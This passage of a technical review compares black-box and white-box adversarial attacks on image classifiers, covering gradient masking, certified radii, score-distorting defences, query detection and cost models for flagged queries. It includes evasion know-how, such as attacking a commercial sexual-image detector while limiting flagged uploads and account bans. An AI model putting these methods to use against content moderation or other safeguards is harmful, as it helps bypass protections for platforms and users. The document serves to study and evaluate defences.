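*RoBIC* describes VGG16 and AdvProp as exceptions to the negative trend, but even without them the correlation is weak. With 15 models, a correlation between about −0.5 and 0.5 could plausibly be due to chance. Removing two other models makes the correlation positive. The data support the weaker claim that white-box robustness is a poor predictor of black-box robustness among ordinary networks.

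The paper also gives contradictory explanations of what the two measures indicate. In its results section, white-box robustness indicates how close images are to the decision boundary, and black-box robustness indicates how complex the boundary is. In its conclusion, black-box robustness indicates the distance to the boundary, and white-box robustness indicates the boundary's curvature.

The explanation in the results section fits the measurements better. On EfficientNet, three white-box attacks converged to the same half-distortion given enough steps, which suggests they were close to the true distance. Among the black-box attacks, SurFree and RayS stopped improving within 3,000 queries, at different distortions, while QEBA and GeoDA were still improving after 5,000.

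On all 16 models, the white-box attack found smaller changes than SurFree, by a factor of about 4 to nearly 50. Adversarial examples therefore exist much closer to the images than the ones SurFree found, and the black-box half-distortion depends heavily on how well SurFree searches. The shape of the boundary may be one reason the search works better on some models than others, but the benchmark didn't measure that shape.

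### Nine defended models

Djilani and colleagues chose nine defended ImageNet networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. They ran 14 black-box attacks on each network, using 5,000 images and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Ten of these are *transfer attacks*, which build an adversarial example on a surrogate model and send it to the target without using the target's outputs to improve it. Two more, BASES and TREMBA, combine surrogates with queries. The other two, Square Attack and the decision-based SignFlip, rely on queries alone, and each could make up to 1,000 queries per image.

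The study gives results for both of these attacks on seven of the networks.

| Network | AutoAttack success | Square Attack success | SignFlip success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 4.60% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 4.29% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87% | 15.09% | 3.79% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01% | 8.90% | 1.63% |
| Swin-B | 27.14% | 8.71% | 1.28% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.65% |
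| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 8.56% | 1.42% |

Square Attack ranks the seven networks in the same order as AutoAttack. SignFlip has a rank correlation of 0.82 with AutoAttack and differs from AutoAttack's order only among the last four. The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because AutoAttack includes Square Attack. The last four networks are also too close to separate, since Square Attack's success rates on them differ by only 0.34 percentage points.

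The transfer attacks agree less well with AutoAttack. Among the three ResNets, all ten succeeded least often on ResNet-18, where AutoAttack succeeded most often. Most of these attacks used an ordinary WideResNet-50-2 as their surrogate, which resembles the two larger ResNets more closely than ResNet-18. Their success rates were below 3% on all three networks and probably reflect this resemblance as well as the robustness of the target.

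Djilani and colleagues found that black-box success rates stop falling among the four networks most robust to AutoAttack. These four differ little in white-box robustness, with AutoAttack success rates from 25.48% to 27.14%. The network with the lowest rate is an ensemble that combines an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one. The black-box attack BASES fooled this ensemble on 4.77% of images, a higher rate than on any of the other eight networks.

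Djilani and colleagues suggest that the ensemble is vulnerable because its ordinary half resembles the attacker's ordinary surrogates, and their follow-up test supports this. With ordinary surrogates, BASES succeeded on 4.77% of images against the ensemble and 1.26% against Swin-L. With adversarially trained surrogates, the rates were 11.77% and 12.55%, so the ensemble was no longer the easier target. A black-box ranking of these two networks therefore depends on which surrogates the attacker has.

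### Why the two studies are compatible

*RoBIC* mostly compares ordinary networks that are all fragile under white-box attack. Apart from the adversarially trained ResNet-50, their white-box half-distortions lie between 0.08 and 0.31. The ℓ∞ budget in *RobustBlack* allows changes of up to 4 brightness steps. With that budget, AutoAttack would probably fool all 15 ordinary networks on nearly every image, so its results would not rank them usefully. The nine defended networks differ much more, with accuracies under AutoAttack between about 25% and 60%.

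The black-box results in *RoBIC* agree with the white-box results when the difference in white-box robustness is large. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 has a white-box half-distortion eight times the next-highest and a black-box half-distortion almost twice the next-highest. Both studies therefore support using black-box attacks to detect large differences in robustness, but not to rank networks with similar robustness.

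White-box rankings can also change with the perturbation budget. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) describe one benchmark in which transformers were more robust than convolutional networks and another in which they had no advantage. They attribute the conflict to the different budgets. A disagreement between a white-box and a black-box ranking is hard to interpret unless both use the same norm and ε.

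### Success rates agree better than query counts

*RoBIC* fixes the number of queries and measures the distortion, while *RobustBlack* fixes both the query and distortion budgets and measures the success rate. Neither study measures how many queries an attack needs before it succeeds. The CIFAR-10 tests by Dong and colleagues come closer because they track accuracy as the number of queries grows to 20,000. Their results at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 also allow a direct comparison with white-box attacks.

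The table shows accuracy after BIM, a white-box attack that takes repeated gradient steps, and after two score-based attacks. NATTACK learns a distribution of changes likely to fool the model.

| Model | BIM (white-box) | NES | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES (adversarial training) | 56.8% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| PGD-AT (adversarial training) | 48.3% | 65.5% | 48.6% |
| Convex (certified training) | 34.3% | 44.0% | 33.1% |
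| RSE (random noise) | 23.5% | 79.7% | 48.6% |
| ADP (ensemble) | 12.2% | 12.1% | 2.4% |
| JPEG compression | 3.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| DeepDefense | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Undefended ResNet-56 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

NES ranks the models in the same order as BIM except for RSE, whose random outputs make NES's gradient estimates unreliable. The rank correlation between the two attacks is 0.86 with RSE and 1 without it. NATTACK's results for the two adversarially trained models and the certified one are within about 1 percentage point of BIM's.

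As the query budget grows, the success rate of a good black-box attack approaches the share of images that have an adversarial example within the perturbation budget. A good white-box attack estimates the same share. At 20,000 queries, the two success rates therefore measure nearly the same quantity and should agree unless one of the attacks works badly.

Ranking models by the number of queries needed for each successful attack doesn't have to give the same order as ranking them by white-box robustness. *BlackboxBench*, for example, reports similar average query counts for ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

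### When the black-box attack is the better test

Someone who has a model's weights can run it privately and make as many queries as they like. Any image that a black-box attack fools is therefore also within reach of a white-box attacker. If $A_{\text{white}}$ and $A_{\text{black}}$ are the accuracies that remain after each kind of attack on the same images, the model's true robust accuracy satisfies

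$$A_{\text{true}} \le \min\{A_{\text{white}},\,A_{\text{black}}\}.$$

If the black-box figure is lower, the white-box attack missed adversarial examples, often because of gradient masking. In the CIFAR-10 table, BIM left ADP with 12.2% accuracy while NATTACK left it with 2.4%, so an evaluator who relied on BIM would have overestimated ADP's robustness.

The ℓ∞-trained digit classifier that kept 94.9% accuracy under SignHunter but only 2.4% under Square Attack is a much clearer case. Andriushchenko and colleagues also attacked it with projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box attack that follows the gradient in small steps and brings the image back within the perturbation budget whenever a step exceeds it. PGD can get stuck, so evaluators often restart it from several random points and count an image as fooled if any attempt succeeds. Square Attack was run once, with up to 10,000 queries.

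| ℓ2 budget | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 100 restarts | Bandits | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 80.1% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 32.4% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 12.5% | 0.6% |

The figures are robust accuracies, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. At a budget of 2.0, PGD with 100 restarts missed adversarial examples for at least 43% of the images. But not every black-box attack is a good check. At the same budget, Bandits, SimBA and SignHunter all left accuracy higher than a single PGD attempt did. Bandits can suffer from gradient masking because it estimates gradients, while SimBA and SignHunter try only a restricted set of changes.

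Andriushchenko and colleagues found the same problem with logit squeezing, a defence that discourages large *logits*, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. On one digit classifier with this defence, PGD left 70.6% accuracy after a single attempt and 5.0% with 10,000 restarts. Square Attack reduced accuracy to 2.6% in one run of up to 20,000 queries.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, explain one way in which gradients disappear. Many white-box attacks try to increase the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient is

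$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. Suppose the cat photograph has a logit of 12 for tabby cat and 7 for lynx, with all other classes far behind. The probability of lynx is then about 0.7%. If the developer multiplies every logit by 100, the label of every picture stays the same, but the probability of lynx falls to about $10^{-217}$. A computer using ordinary single-precision numbers rounds this to 0 and the probability of tabby cat to 1. Every term in the gradient is now 0, and the attack has no direction to follow.

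Croce and Hein found that almost all components of the gradient were exactly 0 for one published CIFAR-10 defence. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD much more effective.

Square Attack avoids this problem if it can see the logits, because it only checks whether a change lowers the margin, and multiplying all logits by 100 doesn't affect that. But if it sees only the rounded probabilities, the margin stays at 1 until the image is close to the decision boundary, and Square Attack then gets little more information than a decision-based attack.

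Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that one attack's weakness would not decide the result. It has four parts:

1. a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the cross-entropy loss;
2. the same method with a loss that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled;
3. FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest successful change;
4. Square Attack, with one run of 5,000 queries.

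An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein tested over 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. On all nine digit classifiers in these tests, Square Attack was stronger than any of the white-box attacks.

AutoAttack includes Square Attack to find adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. A model's AutoAttack accuracy is the same whether Square Attack takes 5 queries or 5,000 to find one, so it doesn't measure how many queries an attacker would need.

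Gradient masking also can't explain the *RoBIC* results. A masked model would look more robust to the white-box attack than to SurFree, but the white-box attack found smaller changes than SurFree did on all 16 models.

### Inside and outside the certified radius

An image's certified radius is a distance within which a proof rules out any change of label. If the radius is at least ε, every attack with that perturbation budget will fail however many queries it makes. Certification therefore limits the whole success-at-budget curve. Let $c(\epsilon)$ be the share of correctly labelled images whose certified radius is at least ε, and $F_A(q)$ the success rate of attack $A$ on correctly labelled images after $q$ queries. Then

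$$F_A(q)\le 1-c(\epsilon)\quad\text{for every attack } A \text{ and every } q.$$

If 40% of the images have a large enough certified radius, no attack can succeed on more than 60% of the images, however many queries it uses. Attack experiments can't guarantee such a limit.

The certificate gives no information about how many queries an attack needs to find an adversarial example outside the certified radius. The nearest one may lie just outside the radius or much further away, and an attack may find one on its first query or its millionth. Two models with identical certified radii can therefore have very different query counts.

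Dong and colleagues tested the Convex model at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, although it was trained to certify robustness at 2/255. At the larger budget, it was less robust to both BIM and the score-based attacks than the two adversarially trained models, even though neither of those had a certificate.

For ImageNet networks, researchers often use *randomised smoothing*. It adds random noise to many copies of the picture and returns the label that the network gives most often. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, there are two classes, and the network gives the winning label with probability $p$. The certified ℓ2 radius is then

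$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.99, the radius is 0.58. For the cat photograph, this is equivalent to changing every value by about 0.4 of a brightness step, well below the ℓ2 budget of 5 that many attack papers use.

Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, compared certified radii with the results of black-box attacks. They ran SurFree, HopSkipJump and RayS on 200 ImageNet images, with up to 2,000 queries each. The adversarial examples they found were at least 30 times as far from the originals as the certified radius. The two results are consistent because the certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example and a successful attack gives an upper bound, so the true distance could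 be anywhere between them.

The settings that gave the largest certified radii were often poor choices against the attacks. Maho and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 on noisy images so that it could be smoothed with σ = 0.25. It had larger certified radii than an ordinary ResNet-50 smoothed with σ = 0.15, but about the same accuracy and resistance to attack. Against RayS, it was less robust than the ordinary ResNet-50 without smoothing.

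Changing the number of noisy copies also moves the two measures in opposite directions. The operator has to estimate $p$ from the copies and can't show that it is close to 1 with only a few. Even if all 100 copies get the same label, the largest radius that can be certified with 99.9% confidence at σ = 0.25 is about 0.38. With 100,000 copies it is about 0.95. Yet all three attacks did worse with fewer copies, because the classifier's answers near the boundary became more random. HopSkipJump and SurFree were affected more than RayS, which depends less on finding the boundary exactly.

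*Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports a measure closer to a query count. Its attack looks for a distribution of altered images, most of which are guaranteed to fool the model. Training the model on noisy images with σ = 0.25 roughly doubled the paper's measure of query use and made the necessary changes considerably larger, but the attack still achieved its guaranteed 90% chance of success in 87.2% of cases. The paper concludes that smoothing with σ = 0.25 can certify at most 12.8% of images. That limit can apply only to radii at least as large as the attack's changes, because an image certified at a smaller radius can still be misclassified after a larger change.

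## Defences that raise the query count

An operator can make a network harder to attack by making its outputs less useful for finding adversarial examples, even though all of those examples remain. Some defences add random noise, so the same picture gets slightly different scores each time. Others keep the label but report misleading scores. Both are roughly the black-box equivalent of gradient masking, which makes gradients less useful to a white-box attacker.

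### How noise hides a small change

Suppose the cat photograph has a margin of 0.86 and a new square would lower it to 0.85. The operator adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every margin it reports. The attacker compares two noisy numbers, and the noise in their difference has a standard deviation of $0.05\sqrt{2}\approx 0.07$, seven times the 0.01 drop. The comparison is correct only about 56% of the time.

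The attacker can send each picture several times and average the answers. If the true difference is Δ and the noise has standard deviation σ, identifying the better picture with 95% confidence takes

$$n \ge 2\left(\frac{1.645\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

queries per picture, or 136 in this example. Halving the noise reduces this to 34, and so does testing a change with twice the effect. Real attacks can also manage with much less than 95% confidence, since they take many steps and only need most of them to help.

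Published defences add the noise to the input pixels (input noise), the output of an inner layer (feature noise) or the raw scores (logit noise). *Random Logit Scaling* compares all three with its own defence, RLS, on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05 in the ℓ∞ norm and up to 10,000 queries. Each cell gives the success rate and the mean number of queries over successful attacks.

| Defence | Accuracy lost | Square Attack | SignHunter | NES |
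|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% / 74 | 100% / 314 | 99.3% / 1,406 |
| Input noise (level 0.02) | 2.1% | 75.5% / 179 | 52.2% / 506 | 83.8% / 2,998 |
| Feature noise | 0.2% | 77.5% / 509 | 58.0% / 527 | 79.6% / 2,480 |
| Logit noise | 2.2% | 87.8% / 217 | 76.5% / 418 | 78.4% / 2,535 |
| RLS (multiplier from 0.5 to 1,000) | 0% | 48.5% / 14 | 21.4% / 104 | 56.9% / 2,651 |

None of these attacks was adapted to the defence. In a separate test on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Square Attack was adapted by averaging the network's answers to repeated queries. Without a defence, Square Attack fooled the network on every image, with a mean of 115 queries. Against input noise at level 0.01, it succeeded on 89.8% of images with a mean of 310 queries when it didn't average, and on 97.0% with a mean of 1,264 when it averaged 25 answers per step. The noise therefore protected about 3% of images from the averaging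 attack and raised the mean query count for the rest roughly 11-fold. Averaging 100 answers per step lowered the success rate to 83.7%, probably because the query budget then allowed too few steps.

### Multiplying the scores by a random number

RLS draws a new random positive number for each query and multiplies all the logits by it. The classes keep their order, so the label never changes. If the logits are 12 for tabby cat and 7 for lynx, the reported gap can be anything from 2.5 to 5,000.

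Square Attack keeps a picture only if its margin is the lowest so far. One unusually small multiplier can produce a falsely low margin that later pictures almost never beat, so the attack stalls. This probably explains why its mean query count fell from 74 to 14 on ResNet-50 while its success rate halved, since only the attacks that succeeded early were left in the average. That average alone would make the defence seem to have left the network five times easier to fool.

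In another of the paper's tests, raising the budget from 1,000 queries to 10,000 increased Square Attack's success rate against RLS only from 44.5% to 46.2%. This plateau shows only that the attack is stuck, though the paper takes it as a sign of genuine robustness. Square Attack fooled the undefended networks on every image at this ε, and RLS doesn't change any labels, so all those adversarial examples still exist.

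Averaging 25 to 100 answers per step raised the success rate against RLS to between 62% and 76%. An attacker who sees the logits, as the paper assumes, could do without averaging. If the third-highest logit is 4, the gap between the first two classes divided by the gap between the first and third is

$$\frac{12-7}{12-4}=0.625,$$

and any multiplier cancels out. AutoAttack already uses a loss of this kind in one of its white-box attacks. The paper's adaptive attack on RLS only averages, so its results may greatly overstate how well the defence would do against an attacker who uses the ratio.

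### Making progress look like failure

*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) replaces random noise with a fixed rule. Its defence, AAA, divides the possible margins into intervals of length 6. Within each interval, the reported margin rises as the true margin falls, so an attacker getting closer to a wrong label appears to be getting further away. AAA also makes the network's confidence scores more accurate for ordinary users.

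*Dashed Line Defense* describes a less predictable rule, DLD, which cuts each interval into narrow bands and alternates between two formulas. As the true margin falls, the reported margin falls in one set of bands and rises in the other. The table shows the reported margin under both rules, with the settings from the papers, for a picture whose true margin is falling towards zero.

| True margin | Margin reported by AAA | Margin reported by DLD |
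|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

An attacker who knows the rule can look for higher margins against AAA. An attacker who moves from 5.1 to 5.0 against DLD sees a large improvement and then rejects all the better pictures that follow in the table. Looking for higher margins doesn't help either, because the attacker would then keep the picture at 5.1.

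Chen and colleagues tested AAA against six score-based attacks. On an ImageNet WideResNet-50 with ε = 4/255, Square Attack with 2,500 queries left 9.3% accuracy without the defence and 62.5% with it. They found that attackers could weaken AAA by searching for higher margins, and proposed a second version in which the reported margin follows a smooth wave. After 100 queries on CIFAR-10, this version kept over 76% accuracy against both adaptive attacks they tried.

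Two papers from 2026 broke the wave version in the same way. The attack looks for lower margins until it stops making progress, then for higher ones, and keeps alternating. In *Random Logit Scaling*, this raised Square Attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 45.8% to 81.4%. *Dashed Line Defense* reports the accuracy of an ImageNet WideResNet-50 under four versions of Square Attack, with ε = 0.05 and 2,500 queries.

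| Version of Square Attack | No defence | AAA, original | AAA, wave | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Alternates direction | 5.9% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Accepts some worse pictures | 36.4% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Accepts fewer worse pictures over time | 58.1% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

DLD's lowest accuracy under attack, 60.9%, is well above AAA's, but it comes from a weak test of DLD. The attack that produced it left the undefended network with 58.1% accuracy, while the standard attack left that network with 1.6%.

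The paper also proves an upper limit on the standard attack's chance of beating a randomised version of DLD, even with unlimited queries. If the margin starts at 6 or more and always moves by less than 0.5 per step, the chance is at most $0.5^{11}$, or about 1 in 2,000. The standard attack still fooled the network on about 28% of images with either version of DLD, so many real attacks must start closer to the boundary or take larger steps.

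### Attackers who ignore the scores

RLS and DLD leave every label unchanged, and AAA changes very few, so decision-based attacks work about as well as they do without the defence. All three papers acknowledge this, but those on AAA and RLS argue that it matters little because decision-based attacks need thousands of queries. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Chen and colleagues, the undefended network kept 94.1% accuracy after 2,500 queries from one such attack at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, while Square Attack reduced it to 0.3%.

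Newer attacks have made this argument out of date for untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on ordinary ImageNet networks. At ε = 0.05, DPAttack used labels alone to fool a ResNet-50 on 97.5% of images within 1,000 queries. That is about twice the success rate that Square Attack reached against RLS with 10,000 queries. DPAttack's median was 39 queries, compared with 11 for Square Attack on an undefended ResNet-50. If these figures hold for the same set of weights, distorting the scores can raise the median only about 3.5-fold.

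This sets an upper limit on what a label-preserving defence can achieve, because the attacker still has the labels even if the scores are useless. The possible gain is larger for targeted attacks, where decision-based methods still need far more queries. An operator could get the same protection by returning only labels, but AAA and DLD let honest users keep nearly correct scores.

### Noisy labels

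Input and feature noise can change the label from one query to the next, which also disrupts decision-based attacks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that HopSkipJump performs badly under this noise and built PopSkipJump to replace it.

1. It replaces binary search with a statistical model of how the probability of the correct label changes along the line between the two pictures. Each query goes where the answer should be most informative, and the search also estimates how noisy the labels are.
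2. It uses this estimate to choose the number of random directions to test, so that the estimated direction is as accurate as HopSkipJump's would be without noise.
3. It tests points further from the boundary, because answers very close to it are often almost random.

If a share ν of the yes-or-no answers is wrong, the second step multiplies the number of direction queries by

$$\frac{1}{(1-2\nu)^2}.$$

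If a fraction $p$ of a classifier's yes-or-no answers are wrong at random, an attacker needs roughly $1/(1-2p)^2$ times as many queries to average out the errors. This factor is 1.23 for 5% wrong answers, 1.56 for 10% and 25 for 40%. The table shows the effect of randomly replacing some of the labels from a digit classifier. Distances are median ℓ2 distances divided by $\sqrt{d}$, so 0.006 is a typical change of about 1.5 brightness steps per pixel.

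| Labels replaced | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three answers | PopSkipJump | Queries by PopSkipJump relative to HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 1.1 times |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 1.4 times |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 | 1.4 times |

Replacing one label in ten made HopSkipJump's changes to the input six times as large. PopSkipJump avoided this with about 40% more queries. Majority voting used more than twice as many queries as PopSkipJump and did worse.

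PopSkipJump reached about the same distances against input noise, random cropping and dropout (which switches off random parts of the network) as HopSkipJump did on the undefended networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that these defences add almost no robustness, which is true when robustness is measured by distance. The defences still raise the number of queries, and at high noise levels one attack may need a million.

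An evaluator can easily mistake noise for robustness. RSE, for example, adds random noise inside the network and averages the predictions. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Dong and colleagues, it was the most robust of the eight models against NES but only the fourth most robust against the white-box attack BIM, which they adapted to average over the noise. The smallest successful changes had a median size of about 75 brightness steps with NES and fewer than 5 with BIM. RSE is still more robust than the undefended network, but much less robust than it appeared against NES.

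### Recognising similar queries

A system can also look for the long run of nearly identical pictures that most attacks send. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) does this by comparing short fingerprints. It rounds the pixel values, hashes overlapping strips of the picture with a secret key and keeps 50 of the hashes as the picture's fingerprint. If more than 25 match those of any earlier picture, it flags the query as part of an attack.

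One detection system caught NES, HopSkipJump and a combinatorial score-based attack after an average of 2 to 7 queries, and Boundary Attack after 19 to 48. Fewer than 0.1% of ordinary pictures triggered a false alarm. When the system rejected every query it detected, none of the attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries. Researchers later designed attacks to avoid this kind of detection.

### Measuring a defended model

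An attacker who already has an adversarial example for a network can still fool it with one query after the operator installs RLS or DLD. A standard attack may need a hundred times as many queries even though the defence has made no image more robust. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that AAA doesn't improve worst-case robustness and that an AutoAttack evaluation would wrongly show an improvement.

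An evaluator therefore has to measure the count with attacks adapted to the defence. These should try several amounts of averaging if the answers are noisy; if the scores are altered, the evaluator should try to undo the alteration and also run a strong decision-based attack. The adapted attack should also work well on the undefended network, but the strongest attack on DLD does not.

Chen and colleagues object that real attackers don't know which defence they face. Finding out takes queries and skilled work, so a defence that fails against an informed attacker may still stop most others. Even an informed attacker may need more queries. The alternating attack on the wave version of AAA averaged 2,946 queries per success, about 26 times as many as Square Attack needed on the undefended network. *Random Logit Scaling* adds that longer attacks are easier to detect.

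These are good reasons to use such a defence where queries are expensive or an operator watches for attacks. They matter less once an attacker publishes a method that others can copy, and hardly at all where queries are free. An evaluator can cover both cases by reporting results for uninformed and informed attackers.

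## What should count as one query

How much extra queries deter an attacker depends on the expense or risk of each one, which can differ greatly between queries to the same model. Debenedetti and colleagues attacked a commercial detector of sexual images with RayS and with their own variant of RayS. To reach the same median ℓ∞ distance of 32/255, RayS needed 225 queries and the variant 311. The detector classified the picture as sexual in 172 of the RayS queries, but in only 79 of the variant's.

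The detector's API charges the same for every query, so RayS is cheaper for an attacker who only has to pay for queries. On a social network that restricts an account after seven such uploads, RayS would use up 25 accounts and the variant 12, so an attacker who compared only the total number of queries would choose the wrong attack.

### Information per query

A query counts as one whether it returns 1,000 scores or a single label. Kaneko and Baldwin suggest instead measuring how many bits of information each reply reveals. If an attack needs $N$ queries and each reply reveals $I$ bits about what the attacker wants to know, the attacker collects about $N \times I$ bits in total. When this product stays the same across different kinds of output, a plot of $\log N$ against $\log I$ is a straight line with a slope of −1.

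For the two attacks that adapted to earlier replies, the average slopes for the seven language models were between −1.03 and −0.97. The number of bits per successful attack therefore varied much less than the number of queries.

A third attack only rephrased its request and ignored earlier replies. Its slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, so more informative replies hardly helped it. The number of bits in a reply measures how much an attacker could learn from it, but a given attack may use very little of that information.

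Bits are also harder to measure than queries. Kaneko and Baldwin had to train a neural network to estimate $I$, which took about two hours per run on a high-end GPU. The result also depends on the model's settings, since making the replies less random reduced the information in each one and raised the number of queries needed.

The best available attack may not need fewer queries when a service returns more information. In their survey of 164 attacks, Suya and colleagues found only one designed for services that return scores for just the top few classes. They adapted Square Attack to a service that returns the top label with its score. In targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries, SignFlip, which uses only the label, mostly did better. Differences in query counts between these two kinds of access therefore partly reflect how much researchers have worked on each.

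White-box attacks need another unit. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) counts each forward pass and each backward pass through the network as one query. Computing the full gradient for the cat photograph then takes two queries, while ZOO would need 301,056 to estimate it from scores. A white-box attacker therefore learns far more from 200 queries than a black-box attacker does, though the two attacks may need similar amounts of computing.

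Cinà and colleagues count passes through the model because researchers often compare white-box attacks after equal numbers of iterations, and an iteration can take two passes in one attack and many more in another that restarts or searches for good settings along the way. *AttackBench* counts the passes automatically and stops every attack at the same limit. It also records running time, since attacks with the same number of passes can differ in how much other computation they do.

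### Waiting for answers

The 30-round HopSkipJump attack on the cat photograph makes about 11,200 queries to estimate directions and 780 for binary searches, plus a few to test step lengths. An attacker can send the direction queries within a round together because they don't depend on each other, but has to send the queries in a binary search one at a time because each depends on the previous answer.

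Suppose the service answers in a fifth of a second and accepts any number of queries at once. If we leave out the step-length tests, sending every query separately takes about 40 minutes. Sending each round's direction queries together cuts this to under 3 minutes, for 30 batches and 780 binary-search queries sent one at a time. The binary searches then take up 96% of the waiting time, though they are less than 7% of the queries.

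The standard Square Attack can't save time this way because each new square builds on the result of the last one. With 12,000 queries it would take the full 40 minutes, about 15 times as long as HopSkipJump with nearly the same count.

Sending queries in batches can increase the number an attack uses. Debenedetti and colleagues ran some of their searches in batches of 100 to save time, but counted the queries as if the attacker had sent them one by one and stopped as soon as possible. An attacker who really sent whole batches would finish sooner but would also send queries that one who sent them singly could have avoided.

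### Flagged queries

Debenedetti and colleagues separate the two kinds of cost with a simple formula:

$$\text{cost}=Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}.$$

Every query has a base cost $c_0$, which covers fees, bandwidth and rate limits. A flagged query also has a penalty $c_{\text{flagged}}$, such as bringing the attacker closer to losing an account. This penalty is implicitly zero in most published query counts.

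In their ImageNet tests, a query counts as flagged if the network returns the original label. At least about half of the queries were flagged for every attack they tested. In the ℓ∞ tests, 244 of 328 queries (74%) were flagged for RayS and 1,789 of 3,591 (50%) for HopSkipJump. In the ℓ2 tests, the share ranged from 51% for Opt to 84% for Boundary Attack.

An attack designed to minimise total queries should have about half of them flagged, because each yes-or-no answer then gives a full bit, or an average of two bits per flagged query. If only 1% were flagged, the average would be much less than a bit per query but about 8 bits per flagged query. An attacker who faces heavy penalties for flagged queries may therefore prefer many uninformative queries to a few informative ones.

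Debenedetti and colleagues designed attack variants that make this trade. Across three benchmarks, their ℓ2 variant of HopSkipJump made 1.5 to 1.8 times fewer flagged queries than the original but 350 to 1,400 times as many other queries. On ImageNet, the original made 953 flagged queries and 799 others. The variant made about 611 flagged queries and 1.13 million others, a total they inferred from less demanding runs.

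The variant is worth using when the penalties it avoids exceed the base cost of the extra queries:

$$\frac{c_{\text{flagged}}}{c_0} > \frac{\text{extra queries in total}}{\text{flagged queries avoided}}.$$

For HopSkipJump on ImageNet, this is 1,132,416 divided by 342, or about 3,300. The table gives the same calculation for other variants, using their published ImageNet results.

| Variant | Compared with | Flagged queries avoided | Extra queries in total | Penalty ratio at which it pays |
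|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS variant (ℓ∞) | RayS | 141 | 62 | 0.44 |
| Opt variant (ℓ2) | Opt | 4,289 | 1.66 million | 390 |
| HopSkipJump variant (ℓ2) | HopSkipJump | 342 | 1.13 million | 3,300 |
| Opt variant (ℓ2) | HopSkipJump | 267 | 1.67 million | 6,300 |

The RayS variant is worthwhile even if the penalty is only half the base cost. The ℓ2 variants are worthwhile only if the penalty is very large relative to the base cost, and the required ratio depends on which attack the attacker would otherwise use. The Opt variant looks worthwhile at a ratio of 390 if the alternative is Opt, but the attacker could use HopSkipJump instead.

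Debenedetti and colleagues say their ℓ2 variants need a ratio of around 1,000 to break even. At that ratio, the HopSkipJump variant would still cost 1.8 times as much as the original on ImageNet. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, they estimate real ratios of 1,000 to 10,000, a range that includes the break-even point.

The ratio also depends on how long the attacker can wait. In an example from *Rewriting the Budget*, an attacker loses an account after ten flagged posts and needs another account to make more than 2,400 posts in a day. One flagged query therefore uses up as much of an account as 240 unflagged ones. An attacker who spread the posts over two weeks could make 14 times as many from each account, which would raise the ratio to 3,360.

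Giving flagged queries more weight than unflagged ones may still be too simple, because unflagged queries might carry a penalty too. Someone who sends a million nearly identical pictures could trigger a detector like Blacklight, which compares queries with earlier ones, even if the classifier flags none of them.

### Attacks designed for a given price

*A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2026), the published version of *Rewriting the Budget*, adapts existing attacks to whatever query costs the attacker faces. It sets the cost of an ordinary query to 1 and the full cost of a flagged query to $c^\star$, so $c^\star$ equals 1 plus the penalty ratio. If half of an attack's queries are flagged, each query costs $(c^\star+1)/2$ on average.

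The table shows the preprint's results for HopSkipJump and CGBA, a later decision-based attack, on one ImageNet network. The distances are median ℓ2 distances after each attack has used up its cost budget. The third column is calculated from the average cost per query.

| Cost of a flagged query | Cost budget | Queries if half are flagged | HopSkipJump, original | HopSkipJump, adapted | CGBA, original | CGBA, adapted |
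|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 6,667 | 2.24 | 2.13 | 1.21 | 1.15 |
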